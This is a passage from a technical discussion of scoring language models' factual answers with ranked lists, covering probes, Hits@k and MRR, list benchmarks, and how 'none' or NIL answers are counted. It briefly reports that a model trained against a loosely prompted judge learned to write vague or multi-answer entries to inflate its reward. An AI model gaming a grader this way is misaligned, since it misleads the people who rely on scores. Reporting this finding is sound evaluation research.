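In the methods so far, a correct answer that the model never writes can't enter the ranking (except as a token). An evaluator can get around this by supplying the candidates and asking only for scores. *Inside-Out* uses this approach to define how well a model knows a fact. For each question it forms every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect answer:

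K = pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score / all pairs

K is 1 if every correct answer scores higher than every incorrect one. Different wordings of the correct answer count separately, so a model loses credit if it scores "NYC" above every incorrect answer but "New York City" below one of them.

The same model can have several values of K because there are several ways to score its answers. One score is the probability that the model writes the answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A variant adjusts this probability for length. Another score is the probability that the model replies "True" when the evaluator asks whether the answer is correct. The last score comes from a probe, a simple classifier trained on separate questions, which uses the model's internal activations for a question and an answer to estimate whether the answer is right.

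In one example, the question is which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same model number. The table shows the scores from Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google.

| Candidate | Correct | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
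| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

The two correct candidates, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and the four incorrect ones make eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. The score is the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer ranks higher. When candidates are ranked by the model's probability of writing them, the model would almost always answer BMW. "Volvo" ranks above three incorrect answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so the score is 3/8. When the model judges the candidates instead, "Volvo Buses" rises to a tie for first place with "BMW Group", but a tie earns no credit. The probe ranks both correct answers above all four incorrect ones, which gives 8/8.

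Unlike reciprocal rank, K depends heavily on which wrong answers are in the comparison. If the composer died in Graz, the correct answer is third in the list of five cities, above two of the four wrong ones, so K is 0.5 and the reciprocal rank is 1/3. If the evaluator adds 95 absurd cities that the model ranks at the bottom, K rises to 0.98, while the reciprocal rank stays at 1/3. *Inside-Out* guards against this by taking the wrong answers from the model's own replies, so each one is plausible enough for the model to have produced it.

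The experiment covered about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers at a temperature of 1 and added the gold answer if it was missing. In all 12 combinations of model and question type, K was higher with the probe than with any score based on output probabilities. The average relative difference was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Among the output-based scores, the probability of "True" was always the best, so these models were better at checking an answer than at producing it.

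In 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. In 9% of all questions, the model never generated the gold answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate once it was added. The share was 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the gold answer a probability below 1%. Sampling would not have produced these answers in practice, so a ranking based on sampling understates the model's ability to identify correct answers.

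The probe gave only a small benefit in question answering. Ordinary decoding had an average accuracy of 21.2%, and choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised it to 23.7%. A perfect selector would have reached 44.3%. With the missing gold answers added to the candidates, the probe chose correctly on 32.0% of the questions.

That last figure measures recognition, not recall. The comparison may also be flawed, because the added gold answers come from Wikidata while all the wrong candidates come from the model. If the probe tends to favour names that the model wouldn't write itself, the 9% is too high. Adding wrong names from Wikidata as well would show whether the probe has this bias.

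### Merging and reordering lists

Researchers also combine these methods. Wang, Wang and Huang (2025), in *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, sample several ranked lists for each question and treat them as ballots. Suppose three replies about the composer are "Vienna, Prague, Graz", "Prague, Vienna, Graz" and "Graz, Prague, Vienna". Each city comes first once, so counting only first places gives a tie. The Borda count gives three points for first place, two for second and one for third, so Prague wins with seven points to Vienna's six and Graz's five. Averaging the reciprocal ranks gives the same order (0.67, 0.61 and 0.56). Their third method, instant-runoff voting, eliminates the answers with the fewest first places in rounds until one has a majority.

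With eight lists per question, the Borda count's gain over an ordinary majority vote depended on the model. On fill-in questions based on Wikidata, it raised the accuracy of Qwen-2.5-7B from 70.3% to 79.3%, LLaMA-3-8B from 80.0% to 80.3%, and GPT-4 from 83.0% to 83.3%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 300 questions, in which case GPT-4 gained one correct answer.

The lower ranks may not explain all of this. Wang and colleagues also ran the vote with only one candidate per list, which is equivalent to a majority vote, and it still beat the ordinary majority vote on the Wikidata questions. That difference must come from the prompt or from chance. The prompt does seem to matter, because accuracy on these questions was lower when they took the top answer from a single list, without voting, than when they asked for one answer. An evaluator therefore can't assume that Hits@1 from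 a list equals the model's accuracy when asked for a single answer.

A second system can also reorder the list. In *Reranking Answers of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs*, Salnikov, Le and colleagues (2026) generate candidates with beam search, which extends many partial answers in parallel and keeps the most likely. They use a variant that penalises similar answers, because ordinary beam search often returns many versions of the same one. A program then finds the shortest paths in Wikidata between each candidate and the entities in the question. For the question "Which star of *Titanic* was born in Los Angeles?", the paths for Leonardo DiCaprio include "cast member" and "place of birth". The program writes these paths out as text, and a small trained model scores each candidate using the question and this text.

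On Mintaka, a set of complex questions, reordering the candidates with text from a knowledge graph raised the Hits@1 of T5-Large, an older Google model, from 24.0% to 39.0%. Choosing the most frequent candidate didn't help (22.1%). Little of the gain came from the graph, since the same small model reached 36.6% when it saw only the question and the candidate. Qwen2.5-7B reached 41.4% when it reordered the candidates without the graph, but only 39.3% with the graph's text.

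Salnikov and colleagues found smaller gains for stronger models. When Qwen2.5-7B reordered the candidates from a fine-tuned Mistral model, Hits@1 rose from 46.6% to 51.0%, but it fell to 38.4% when Mistral did the reordering instead. As with search tools, the scores after reordering measure the combined system, not the first model's factual recall.

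## How much higher does a model score when it may give several answers?

*Single Answer Is Not Enough* (Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts that ask for one answer with prompts that ask for a ranked list, using 15 models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 49.2% of a set of medical questions correctly when the prompt asked for one answer. When the prompt asked for a ranked list, 68.5% of its lists contained the correct answer, and the lists averaged only 3.4 entries.

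The questions came from four multiple-choice collections. GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, filtered out those that had no definite answer without their options and rewrote the rest as open questions. About 6,200 of the 10,700 questions remained. The prompt for lists included the instruction "list all possible answers in order from most likely to least likely" and set no limit on their number. GPT-4.1 mini also graded the replies. The percentages below are averages over the four collections.

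| Model | One answer | Anywhere in the list | MRR | Average list length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 68.5 | 58.9 | 3.4 |
| MedGemma 27B | 47.6 | 50.7 | 43.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.2 | 53.0 | 40.5 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 47.0 | 61.7 | 53.8 | 3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.1 | 62.7 | 53.5 | 3.0 |
| MedGemma 4B | 43.2 | 53.3 | 38.7 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.2 | 40.0 | 33.1 | 2.4 |
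| OpenThinker3 7B | 31.0 | 28.6 | 24.5 | 3.1 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1 7B | 3.8 | 35.7 | 27.6 | 4.4 |

The top five models in the table score within about three points of each other when they give one answer, but their scores spread over almost 18 points when they give a list.

Thirteen of the 15 models scored higher with lists. The exceptions were Qwen2.5 7B and OpenThinker3 7B, apparently for different reasons. About a third of OpenThinker3's replies contained no usable list. Without those replies, its list accuracy is about 42%, compared with 31.0% for single answers.

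Qwen2.5 7B always produced a list, but its replies averaged 27 tokens, down from 146 when it gave a single answer. Apparently it wrote out its reasoning before a single answer but not before a list. With a different prompt that included an instruction to reason first, its list accuracy rose to 48.5%, but its lists averaged 186 entries, so extra guesses may account for some of the increase.

HuatuoGPT-o1 has the largest gain, 32 points, but its single-answer score of 3.8% is probably due to formatting failures, because the model often doesn't follow the format a prompt requires.

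### Did the first answer improve?

A list could also help a model by making it consider alternatives before it commits to a first choice. The study doesn't report how often the first entry was correct, but the published figures limit what it can be. Let h be the share of questions with a correct answer anywhere in the list, and a the share with a correct answer in first place. Each correct answer in first place adds 1 to the sum of reciprocal ranks, and each one lower down adds at most 1/2. Therefore

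MRR ≤ a + (h − a)/2, which gives a ≥ 2 × MRR − h

The MRR is also an upper limit on a, because correct first-place answers alone contribute a to it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a therefore lies between 2 × 58.85 − 68.46 = 49.2% and 58.9%. Its accuracy with one answer was 49.2%, so the averages are compatible with anything from no improvement to an improvement of almost ten points.

The correct answer's average position is 1.40. At the lower limit, it would be about 1.28, because every correct answer would be in first or second place, so the true value may be slightly above the limit. But a more detailed table in the same paper has slightly different averages, which give a lower limit of 49.0%. The published averages therefore don't show that the first answer improved.

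For ten of the 15 models, the first entry in the list was correct less often than the single answer. Their mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is lower than their accuracy with one answer, and MRR can't be lower than the share of questions on which the first entry is correct. Qwen3 4B's first entry, for example, was correct at most 40.5% of the time, compared with 47.2% for its single answer.

The results for the separate collections are more informative about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

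| Collection | One answer | First entry, at least | First entry, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 54.7 | 63.3 | 70.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (health) | 52.7 | 59.4 | 67.9 |
| MedXpertQA | 44.5 | 44.6 | 55.9 |
| MedMCQA | 44.8 | 28.8 | 38.6 |

Its first answer was better on MedQA and the health part of MMLU-Pro, and worse on MedMCQA. The limits do not show whether it was better or worse on MedXpertQA.

Even these differences may not come from the model's choices, because the grader had different instructions for the two formats. For single answers, it had to reject any reply that offered several possibilities or was too long. For lists, it applied these rules to each entry separately.

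Under exact matching, Gemini 2.5 Pro's first list entry was correct at least 14.4% of the time, compared with 10.9% for its single answer. The list prompt required entries without any explanation, but the single-answer prompt did not, so list entries may have been more likely to match the gold answer character for character simply because of their format.

### Lists that run to hundreds of entries

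Hits@k and MRR do not penalize extra guesses, and here the evaluator set no cutoff k. MedGemma 4B's lists averaged 95 entries, but most of the lists were probably short. The average and spread of its reply lengths are consistent with nine in ten replies ending early and the rest running to the 8,192-token limit. When a prompt told the model to reason first, almost every reply ran to the limit, with many repeated entries. Despite the longer replies, list accuracy fell by 3.5 points.

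Taveekitworachai and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train models to write lists. The model writes eight replies to a question, a program gives each a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded replies more likely. One reward was list accuracy, which was 1 if any entry contained the gold answer and 0 otherwise. Another was the reciprocal rank of the first such entry. A third, "judged MRR", also used reciprocal rank, but GPT-4.1 mini decided which entries matched, so correct answers that were worded differently could earn credit. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B with prompts that ask for reasoning first.

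| Reward in training | One answer | Anywhere in the list | MRR | Average list length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 43.4 | 48.5 | 38.5 | 185.7 |
| List accuracy | 19.0 | 56.6 | 40.3 | 5.9 |
| MRR | 21.9 | 61.6 | 44.9 | 17.0 |
| Judged MRR | 30.4 | 60.9 | 48.7 | 4.5 |

The model trained on judged MRR found almost as many correct answers as the one trained on plain MRR, with lists about a quarter as long. Small differences in this table mean little, because another run with plain MRR, apparently under the same settings, reached only 55.0% list accuracy, with 4.7 entries per list. The advantage of judged MRR in ranking seems more reliable. A second version, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge during training, had an MRR of 48.0%, while the two plain MRR runs had 44.9% and 41.6%. It also kept its accuracy when giving one answer (43.2%), so training on lists doesn't have to reduce single-answer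 accuracy.

The judge needs strict instructions. When the judge had a simpler prompt, the model learned to write vague entries or to put several answers in one entry. These entries earned high rewards in training, but the model's MRR under the strict grader was only 26.2%.

Qwen3 4B is the clearest example of list accuracy being misleading. After training on list accuracy, it scored 71.6%, above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 68.5%. But its lists averaged 801 entries, and its MRR was 40.6%, almost unchanged from 40.5% before training.

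The researchers then tried a length penalty. They multiplied the reward for a list of n entries by

1 − λ × (n − 1)

or by 0 if this was negative. Take the composer from the earlier sections, with probabilities of 0.55 for Vienna, 0.20 for Prague and 0.10 for Graz. If λ is 0.1 and the reward is the reciprocal rank, the expected reward is 0.55 for Vienna alone, 0.65 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59 for two cities and 0.68 × 0.8 ≈ 0.55 for three, so the model should list two. If λ is 0.3, it should list only Vienna.

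The trained models behaved similarly. Qwen2.5 7B, trained with the plain MRR reward, averaged 4.7 entries per list without a penalty, and its list accuracy was 55.0%. With a penalty of λ = 0.1, it averaged 1.5 entries and list accuracy fell to 36.0%. With λ = 0.3, it averaged 1.2 entries and list accuracy fell to 28.6%.

With λ = 0.5, one of the harshest penalties, the model's lists averaged 1.01 entries, so it was in effect giving one answer. It was correct 26.0% of the time, compared with 46.3% when the prompt asked for one answer in the usual way. The number of guesses can't explain this 20-point gap. Reply length probably explains much of it, since the "lists" averaged 10 tokens and the usual replies 139, and the grader's different instructions may explain some of the rest. Comparing one answer with a list therefore reflects these differences as well as the value of extra guesses, and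 may understate that value for some models.

### Did the model know the answer?

Taveekitworachai and colleagues conclude from the higher list scores that models often know the correct answer but fail to select the one the benchmark accepts. A simpler explanation is that several guesses are more likely than one to include the accepted answer, however well the model chooses its first guess.

In the composer example, a list of three cities scores 30 points higher than Vienna alone, but the model hasn't chosen badly, because Vienna is the best single answer given the information it has. A gain from lists is therefore evidence of poor selection only if the model had enough information to make a better choice.

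Gemini 2.5 Pro ordered its answers quite well. By the limits above, at least 72% of its lists with a correct answer had that answer in first place, compared with about 29% expected for a randomly ordered list of 3.4 entries. On 10% to 19% of all questions, the correct answer appeared only lower in the list. These could be selection errors or reasonable second guesses. To find out, researchers could show the model its own lists in random order and check whether it picks the correct entry more often than it originally ranked it first.

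*Inside-Out* offers an indirect comparison, because it used different models and questions. Its probe chose among a model's sampled answers and gained only about a tenth of the improvement that a perfect selector would have. This suggests that a better selector can achieve only a small part of the improvement possible from a list.

A third explanation is that the first answer was right and the gold answer too narrow. Taveekitworachai and colleagues tested this on 1,149 MedQA questions for which medical experts had recorded all valid answers. They used exact matching to regrade the lists from the model trained on judged MRR. The lists contained the benchmark's own answer for 233 questions and a different valid answer for another 43. Accepting any valid answer therefore raised the score from 20.3% to 24.0%.

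That correction matters, but it is small compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro's 19-point gain. The model's lists were also often incomplete. Of the 233 questions, 155 had more than one valid answer, and the model listed every valid answer for only 55 of those.

Extra guesses could account for most of the gain, even if the model has no hidden knowledge. The other two explanations probably account for some of it, but the study has no measurement that separates poor selection from ordinary uncertainty.

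### Questions that call for a list

In the medical study, a ranked list contains competing guesses at one answer. *ListQA* uses questions with several correct answers, and the model should give all of them. Its 9,045 questions come from Wikipedia tables, and each has 3 to 10 correct items. "Simple" questions require only names, such as the Bruno Mars songs nominated for a particular award. "Complex" questions also require details about each item, such as who received an award and with what result.

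A program pairs each item in a reply with at most one item in the gold answer, choosing the pairs with the most words in common. A model grader then marks each pair as correct or incorrect, and the reply's score is F1. One question asks which films won the Silwerskerm Award for Best Feature Film between 2017 and 2022. The gold answer is *Vaselinetjie*, *Kanarie*, *Poppie Nongena* and *Gaia*. A model replies *Wonderlus*, *Gaia*, *Poppie Nongena*, *Vaselinetjie*. Three of the reply's four items are correct, and it includes three of the four winners, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75. If the reply were scored as ranked guesses, its Hits@1 would be 0, its reciprocal rank 0.5 and its Hits@4 1. These three scores would be the same if the last two films were wrong.

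Even the best models give far from complete lists on such questions. GPT-5.4 had the highest F1 among models that answered without an extended reasoning phase, at 36.5%. With reasoning, a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro from April 2026 reached 60.7% (67.7% on simple questions and 50.3% on complex ones). The main obstacle was recall. When the evaluators supplied the Wikipedia page, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 34.6% to 84.7%, and Gemma 4 31B from 16.0% to 80.5%.

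*ListQA* scores format separately from factual accuracy. Items should be plain names for simple questions and have sub-entries for complex ones, and a reply with fewer than three items gets 0. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.7% on format and GPT-5.4 scored 87.2%, but models that are good at one task aren't always good at the other. On simple questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had an F1 of 48.4% and a format score of only 3.8%, while the small model Ministral 3 3B had an F1 of 5.1% and a format score of 76.3%. A single combined score wouldn't show whether a model lacked the facts or only got the format wrong.

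The two scores can also reward different behaviour. Suppose a question has four correct items and a model is sure of only two. If it lists just those two, its F1 is 0.67. A wrong third item lowers this to 0.57 and a correct one raises it to 0.86, so a guess raises the expected F1 only if its probability of being correct is above one in three. But a list of two items gets a format score of 0, and the prompt tells the model that every answer has 3 to 10 items. A model that follows the prompt has to add a third item even if it is almost certainly wrong, and the benchmark gives no credit for saying that the list is incomplete.

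A ranked list is ordered by the model's confidence, but about 15% of the questions in ListQA require a particular sequence, such as the first eight presidents of the US Senate. On these, Gemini 3.1 Pro's F1 was 55.5% when order didn't count and 43.1% when each item had to be in the right position.

### How many of the listed answers are wrong?

F1 penalizes wrong items, while Hits@k and MRR don't. *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion* criticizes the latter two because they "provide no bounds on precision", which matters to anyone who wants to use the answers. Operators of large databases have demanded very high precision. According to the paper, Google kept its Knowledge Vault out of production partly because its accuracy fell short of 99%.

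Most entries in the medical lists earned no credit. Per 100 questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro listed about 338 answers, and the grader credited 68 of them, or one in five. When it gave single answers, about one in two was correct. MedGemma 4B listed about 9,500 answers per 100 questions, of which 53 earned credit. Qwen3 4B, after training on list accuracy, listed 80,000, of which 72 earned credit. These counts slightly understate the number of correct answers, because some uncredited entries were valid alternatives. A doctor reading five possible diagnoses may not mind four wrong ones, but a program that copies every entry into a database would add mostly errors.

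The paper's alternative is recall at 90% precision. The evaluator sorts a model's predictions for all questions by probability and accepts them from the top until fewer than 90% of the accepted ones are correct. The score is the share of all facts recovered by that point. For example, if there are 1,000 questions with one correct answer each, and precision stays at 90% for the first 200 predictions and then falls, the model has recovered 180 facts and scores 18%.

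The researchers applied this to BERT, already an old model in 2023. On LAMA, BERT-large had placed the correct answer among its top ten tokens for about 60% of the facts. At 90% precision, BERT recovered less than a tenth of the facts for 28 of LAMA's 41 relations. Recovery also depended on which facts were tested. For the capitals of places, BERT recovered 60% on LAMA but only 1% on a much larger random sample from Wikidata. For people's native languages, it recovered 68% on LAMA and 61% on the Wikidata sample.

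Unlike Hits@k, recall at 90% precision measures how much of a model's output someone could use without checking each answer. It also needs more information than a ranked list contains. A list that puts Vienna ahead of Prague doesn't show whether Vienna's probability is 0.95 or 0.30, a limitation that Taveekitworachai and colleagues acknowledge. Without that probability, the evaluator can't tell which first answers to accept.

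## How should "none" be counted in a ranked list?

An evaluator asks which country shares a land border with the Dominican Republic, and a model replies with the ranked list "none, Haiti, Cuba". Haiti is correct, but the reply's score depends on how the evaluator counts "none".

| What the evaluator does with "none" | What remains of the list | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Counts it as an error that fills a rank | none, Haiti, Cuba | 1/2 |
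| Deletes it | Haiti, Cuba | 1 |
| Ends the list there | nothing | 0 |
| Treats it as an abstention | nothing | no score, because the question counts as not attempted |

If one reply in ten looked like this, the choice between deleting "none" and ending the list there would change MRR by 0.1.

Counting "none" as an error makes sense if the word means that no answer exists. The Dominican Republic has a neighbour, so "none" is false, and the model ranked it first, above the correct answer. For Mauritius, "none" would be true and would earn full credit.

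Deleting "none" makes sense if it is only filler. In "Haiti, none, none", deletion leaves one correct name and raises precision from 1/3 to 1. But deletion gives "none, Haiti, Cuba" too much credit, since someone who reads only the first entry doesn't learn about Haiti. Deletion also makes a correct "none" impossible to reward, because the reply for Mauritius becomes an empty list, which has a reciprocal rank of 0.

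If "none" means the model has no further candidates, the list should end there. "Haiti, none, none" then keeps its reciprocal rank of 1, while "none, Haiti, Cuba" gets 0 even though it contains the right answer. That score is harsh, but a program that reads the list up to the first "none" would not find Haiti either. The rule also removes any reward for guessing after "none".

The abstention rule fits a prompt that tells the model to write "none" when it doesn't know. The evaluator should apply this rule only to the first entry, because otherwise "Haiti, none, none" would also count as not attempted.

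The evaluator can't tell from the word "none" alone which meaning applies, so the prompt has to define it, and the scoring rule has to match that definition.

### NIL at TREC

NIST had to choose a rule for TREC 2001, the last round with five ranked responses per question. The 500 questions came from the logs of two web search engines, and NIST warned in *QA Main Task* that the news collection might not contain an answer to every one. Systems could therefore include the response "NIL". Monz and de Rijke, who took part, write in *Tequesta* that a system had to return between one and five responses, each either NIL or an answer with a supporting document.

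NIST dropped eight questions because of problems with them. Of the remaining 492, NIST's *Main Task* (2002) lists 49 whose correct response was NIL. For the other 443, NIL was an error that took up a rank, so a list like "NIL, Haiti, Cuba" would have earned 1/2.

The 49 questions had no *known* answer in the collection. According to NIST's *Question Source*, this means the assessor found none and no system returned a correct answer with a supporting document. For some other questions, the assessors found no answer but a participating system did. Whether a question's gold answer was NIL therefore depended partly on how good the competing systems were.

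Each system also had to give a "final answer" for every question, either the rank of one of its responses or the word "UNSURE". NIST's *Final Answer* says this was because recognising that the collection contains no answer is a different task from recognising that the system doesn't know the answer. A system could make NIL its final answer to claim that the collection had no answer, or list five cities and write "UNSURE". The final answer had no effect on MRR, and NIST learned little from it, because more than half of the systems never answered "UNSURE" and there was not enough data to analyse.

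NIL in the list, meanwhile, invited a hedge. A system that puts NIL in fifth place every time earns 1/5 on each of the 49 unanswerable questions, since its other four responses to them are all wrong. This adds

(49 × 1/5) / 492 ≈ 0.02

to its MRR, less whatever the displaced fifth answers would have earned. A fifth answer also earns 1/5, but only if it is correct and the first four are not. The hedge therefore pays unless that would have happened on at least 49 questions.

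*Data-Intensive Question Answering* (Brill, Lin and colleagues, 2001) describes AskMSR, a Microsoft system that returned its four best answers and then NIL for every question, because the team had no training data for a better method. Its MRR was 0.347, of which NIL contributed 0.02. NIL had a larger effect on Hits@5. AskMSR's list included a correct response for 250 questions (50.8%), and for 49 of those the correct response was the automatic NIL.

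Hedging with NIL is a reasonable response to this scoring rule, which treats NIL as a candidate like any other. Take the composer with five possible cities of death, and suppose that one question in ten has no answer and the system can't tell which. NIL then has a probability of 0.10, and the probabilities of the five cities drop to 0.495, 0.18, 0.09, 0.045 and 0.018. The best list is "Vienna, Prague, NIL, Graz, Brno", with an expected reciprocal rank of 0.65, compared with 0.63 for the five cities without NIL. A system that ranks candidates by its own probability estimates therefore includes NIL in every list, so the presence of NIL no longer distinguishes unanswerable questions from answerable ones.

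Few systems at TREC could make that distinction. NIST's *Detecting No Answer* gives the share of each run's NIL responses that were correct. A run that always returned NIL would score 0.10, and only five runs scored above 0.25. The best run returned NIL for 41 questions, including 31 of the 49 unanswerable ones. The second best returned NIL 82 times and was right 35 times.

After the change to one response per question, NIST reported NIL precision and NIL recall alongside accuracy. *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* (Voorhees, 2004) defines NIL precision as the share of a system's NIL responses that were correct, and NIL recall as the share of unanswerable questions for which the system returned NIL. In 2004, NIL was the correct response to 22 of 230 questions.

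The most accurate system, from Language Computer Corp., had a NIL precision of 0.857 and a NIL recall of 0.545, which fits 12 correct NILs out of 14 returned. The second most accurate, from the University of Wales in Bangor, had a NIL precision of 0.247 and a NIL recall of 0.864, which fits 19 correct out of 77. If so, the Bangor system returned NIL for 58 questions that had answers, which account for most of its 82 errors. Its accuracy alone (0.643) would not show that its main problem was returning NIL too often.

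### An end marker after the last answer

Liu, Moffat and colleagues (2016), in *Quit While Ahead*, propose including the length of the list in the score. In their view, a list of three responses can't be worse than the same three followed by two wrong ones, but most ranking metrics score both the same.

Their method adds an end marker after the last response, whether or not the system wrote one. The marker fills the next rank and has its own value:

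value of the marker = 1, if the question has no correct answer

value of the marker = correct answers listed / all correct answers, otherwise

Suppose a list contains d responses. If the question is unanswerable, all d are wrong, and the marker in position d + 1 is the first correct entry. The adjusted reciprocal rank is therefore

1/(d + 1)

If the question has no answer, an empty list scores 1, a list with one wrong answer scores 1/2, and a list with five wrong answers scores 1/6. If the question has an answer, a list that contains it keeps its ordinary reciprocal rank, and a list that misses it scores 0, because the marker is worth 0 for such questions.

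Whether this makes short lists worthwhile depends on how many questions are unanswerable. Let n be the probability that the question has no answer. Adding a candidate with probability p in position j raises the expected score by p/j if the question has an answer that the candidate matches. It also lowers the score for an unanswerable question from 1/j to 1/(j + 1). The addition therefore pays if

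p > n/(j + 1)

With n = 0.10, as at TREC, the threshold for a fifth city is 0.017. Linz, at 0.018, just exceeds it, so a system that can't identify the unanswerable questions should still list all five cities. If half the questions were unanswerable, Vienna's probability would drop to 0.275 and Prague's to 0.10. The thresholds for the first two positions would be 0.25 and 0.17, so the system should list only Vienna.

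On answerable questions, the adjusted reciprocal rank still ignores wrong answers that come after the correct one. Liu and colleagues also adapt a metric that does not, rank-biased precision. It imagines a reader who looks at the first response and moves on from each response to the next with a fixed probability s. For a question with one correct answer, in position j of a list of d, the adjusted score is

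(1 − s) × s^(j − 1) + s^d

When s = 0.5 and Vienna is correct, "Vienna" alone scores 1, but "Vienna" followed by four wrong cities scores 0.53. A model that assigns probability 0.55 to Vienna and 0.20 to Prague should stop after Vienna, because adding Prague would lower its expected score from 0.55 to 0.51.

To test their metrics, Liu and colleagues rescored 47 of the 67 runs from TREC 2001. If a list contained NIL, they cut it at that point and added the end marker. If a list had fewer than five responses and no NIL, they put the marker after the last response. They left full lists without NIL unchanged and gave them the original score, since a system with five responses may have stopped only because it had reached the limit.

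The order of the systems hardly changed. Kendall's tau between the rankings by original and adjusted reciprocal rank was 0.960. The 47 systems form 1,081 pairs, so about 22 pairs swapped places, ignoring ties. Voorhees found an average correlation of 0.967 for the same year when different assessors judged the answers. The choice of rule for NIL therefore affected the order about as much as the choice of assessor.

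The effect was so small because the new rule changes a score in only two cases. A system loses credit for a correct answer that comes after NIL, and it gains some if it gives a short list without NIL for an unanswerable question. If NIL is in position i of a list for an unanswerable question, cutting the list there leaves i − 1 wrong answers, and the adjusted score is 1/i, the same as before. A system that hedges by putting NIL fifth therefore still earns 1/5 on such a question. (Liu and colleagues found two systems that did this in every list, which matches AskMSR's two submissions.)

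The effect was larger (a tau of 0.870) for average precision, which also rewards finding further correct responses. The results might also differ for language models that decline more often, or for a benchmark with a larger share of unanswerable questions.

### Empty answer sets in the LM-KBC challenges

The LM-KBC challenges don't score rankings, so they don't need a rule for where "none" belongs in one. In *LM-KBC*, Singhania, Nguyen and Razniewski (2022) explain that a database needs a decision to accept or reject each candidate, so participants "could not hide behind ranking metrics". The competition has run yearly since 2022, and AKBC's 2026 task is its fifth edition.

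A system in the challenge submits a set of names, which may be empty, and is scored by F1. The usual formulas for precision and recall fail for empty sets because they divide by zero, so Singhania and colleagues define these cases separately.

| Gold answer | Submitted set | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | empty | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| empty | one or more names | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| one or more names | empty | 1 | 0 | 0 |

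An empty set for Mauritius therefore earns full marks, and a single wrong neighbour reduces the score to 0. The evaluators average the scores over all subjects of a relation, such as "shares a border with", and then over the relations.

Singhania and colleagues submitted an empty set for every question to show how a system that knows nothing would score under this convention. It scored an F1 of 18%, with a precision of 100%. A simple BERT baseline, which accepted only names with a probability of at least 0.5, scored 31%, and the winning GPT-3 system scored 68%. Even the best system named something for 10% of the subjects that had no correct answer.

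Because an empty set has a precision of 1, precision in these results can be higher than the share of submitted answers that are correct. In Kalo and colleagues' results for 2025, one system had a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.03 on the areas of 100 places. If the 2022 convention still applied, these scores fit 95 empty sets, three correct areas and two wrong ones, so only three of the five areas it submitted would be right. The other four systems had a precision between 0.19 and 0.32 on the same places, but each found between 19 and 32 correct areas.

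Recall can be just as misleading, because it is 1 whenever the gold answer is empty, whatever the system submits. On the question of where a person died, the 2025 baseline had a recall of 0.65 but an F1 of 0.08. Under the same convention, it was right about at most eight of the 100 people, so at least 57 must have had an empty gold answer. The lowest recall of any system was 0.58, so at most 58 did.

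Returning an empty set for every person would have scored an F1 of 0.57 or 0.58, higher than the 0.56 of the best system in the competition. For this relation, F1 mostly measures whether a system declines to name a city, so any result needs to be compared with the score for always declining.

The convention can also give full marks to a model that doesn't know the answer. In *LLM2KB*, Nayak and Timmapathini (2023) instructed their models to return an empty list in that case, which counts as correct whenever the gold answer is empty.

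How an empty set is written in the prompt also affects the answers. *Prompting as Probing* (Alivanistos, Báez Santamaría and colleagues, 2022) gave GPT-3 examples that showed the empty set as either an empty list or a list containing the word "None". On the question of which company owns another, F1 was 0.59 with the empty list and 0.77 with "None", a difference of about nine of the 50 companies in the test. But the empty list worked better for neighbouring countries and places of death, and the average over the five relations that allowed empty sets differed by only 0.012.

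Alivanistos and colleagues observed that "None" encourages the model to leave out answers it is unsure of. If that explains the improvement, the model was using "None" to mean "I don't know", and it got credit because many companies in the test had no owner.

In AKBC's 2026 output format, the correct entry for Mauritius is an empty list. If a model writes "None", the participant must convert it to an empty list before submitting, or "None" would count as the name of a country.

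### When should a model stop listing answers?

F1 discourages wrong names, but the evaluator can't adjust how strongly. A direct way to control this is to set a penalty for each wrong name.

Suppose that a correct name earns 1 point, a wrong name costs c points, and an empty list scores 0. A candidate with probability p of being correct then changes the expected score by

p − c × (1 − p)

This is positive if

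p > c/(1 + c)

The model should list every candidate above this threshold and leave out the rest. The table applies the rule to the composer example, using the original probabilities of 0.55 for Vienna, 0.20 for Prague, 0.10 for Graz, 0.05 for Brno and 0.02 for Linz.

| Cost of a wrong name (c) | Threshold | Best list | Expected score | Expected score for all five cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | all five cities | 0.92 | 0.92 |
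| 0.1 | 0.09 | Vienna, Prague, Graz | 0.635 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.50 | Vienna | 0.10 | −3.16 |
| 3 | 0.75 | empty | 0 | −11.32 |

With c = 0, the score is the same as Hits@5, and the model should fill every slot. With c = 3, it should return an empty list, which is an abstention. The model still assigns Vienna the highest probability of any city, but listing it would have an expected score of −0.80.

The right value of c depends on how the answers will be used. A doctor who wants to consider several diagnoses might choose 0.1. A database operator who wants only entries at least 90% likely to be correct would choose 9, since 9/(1 + 9) = 0.9.

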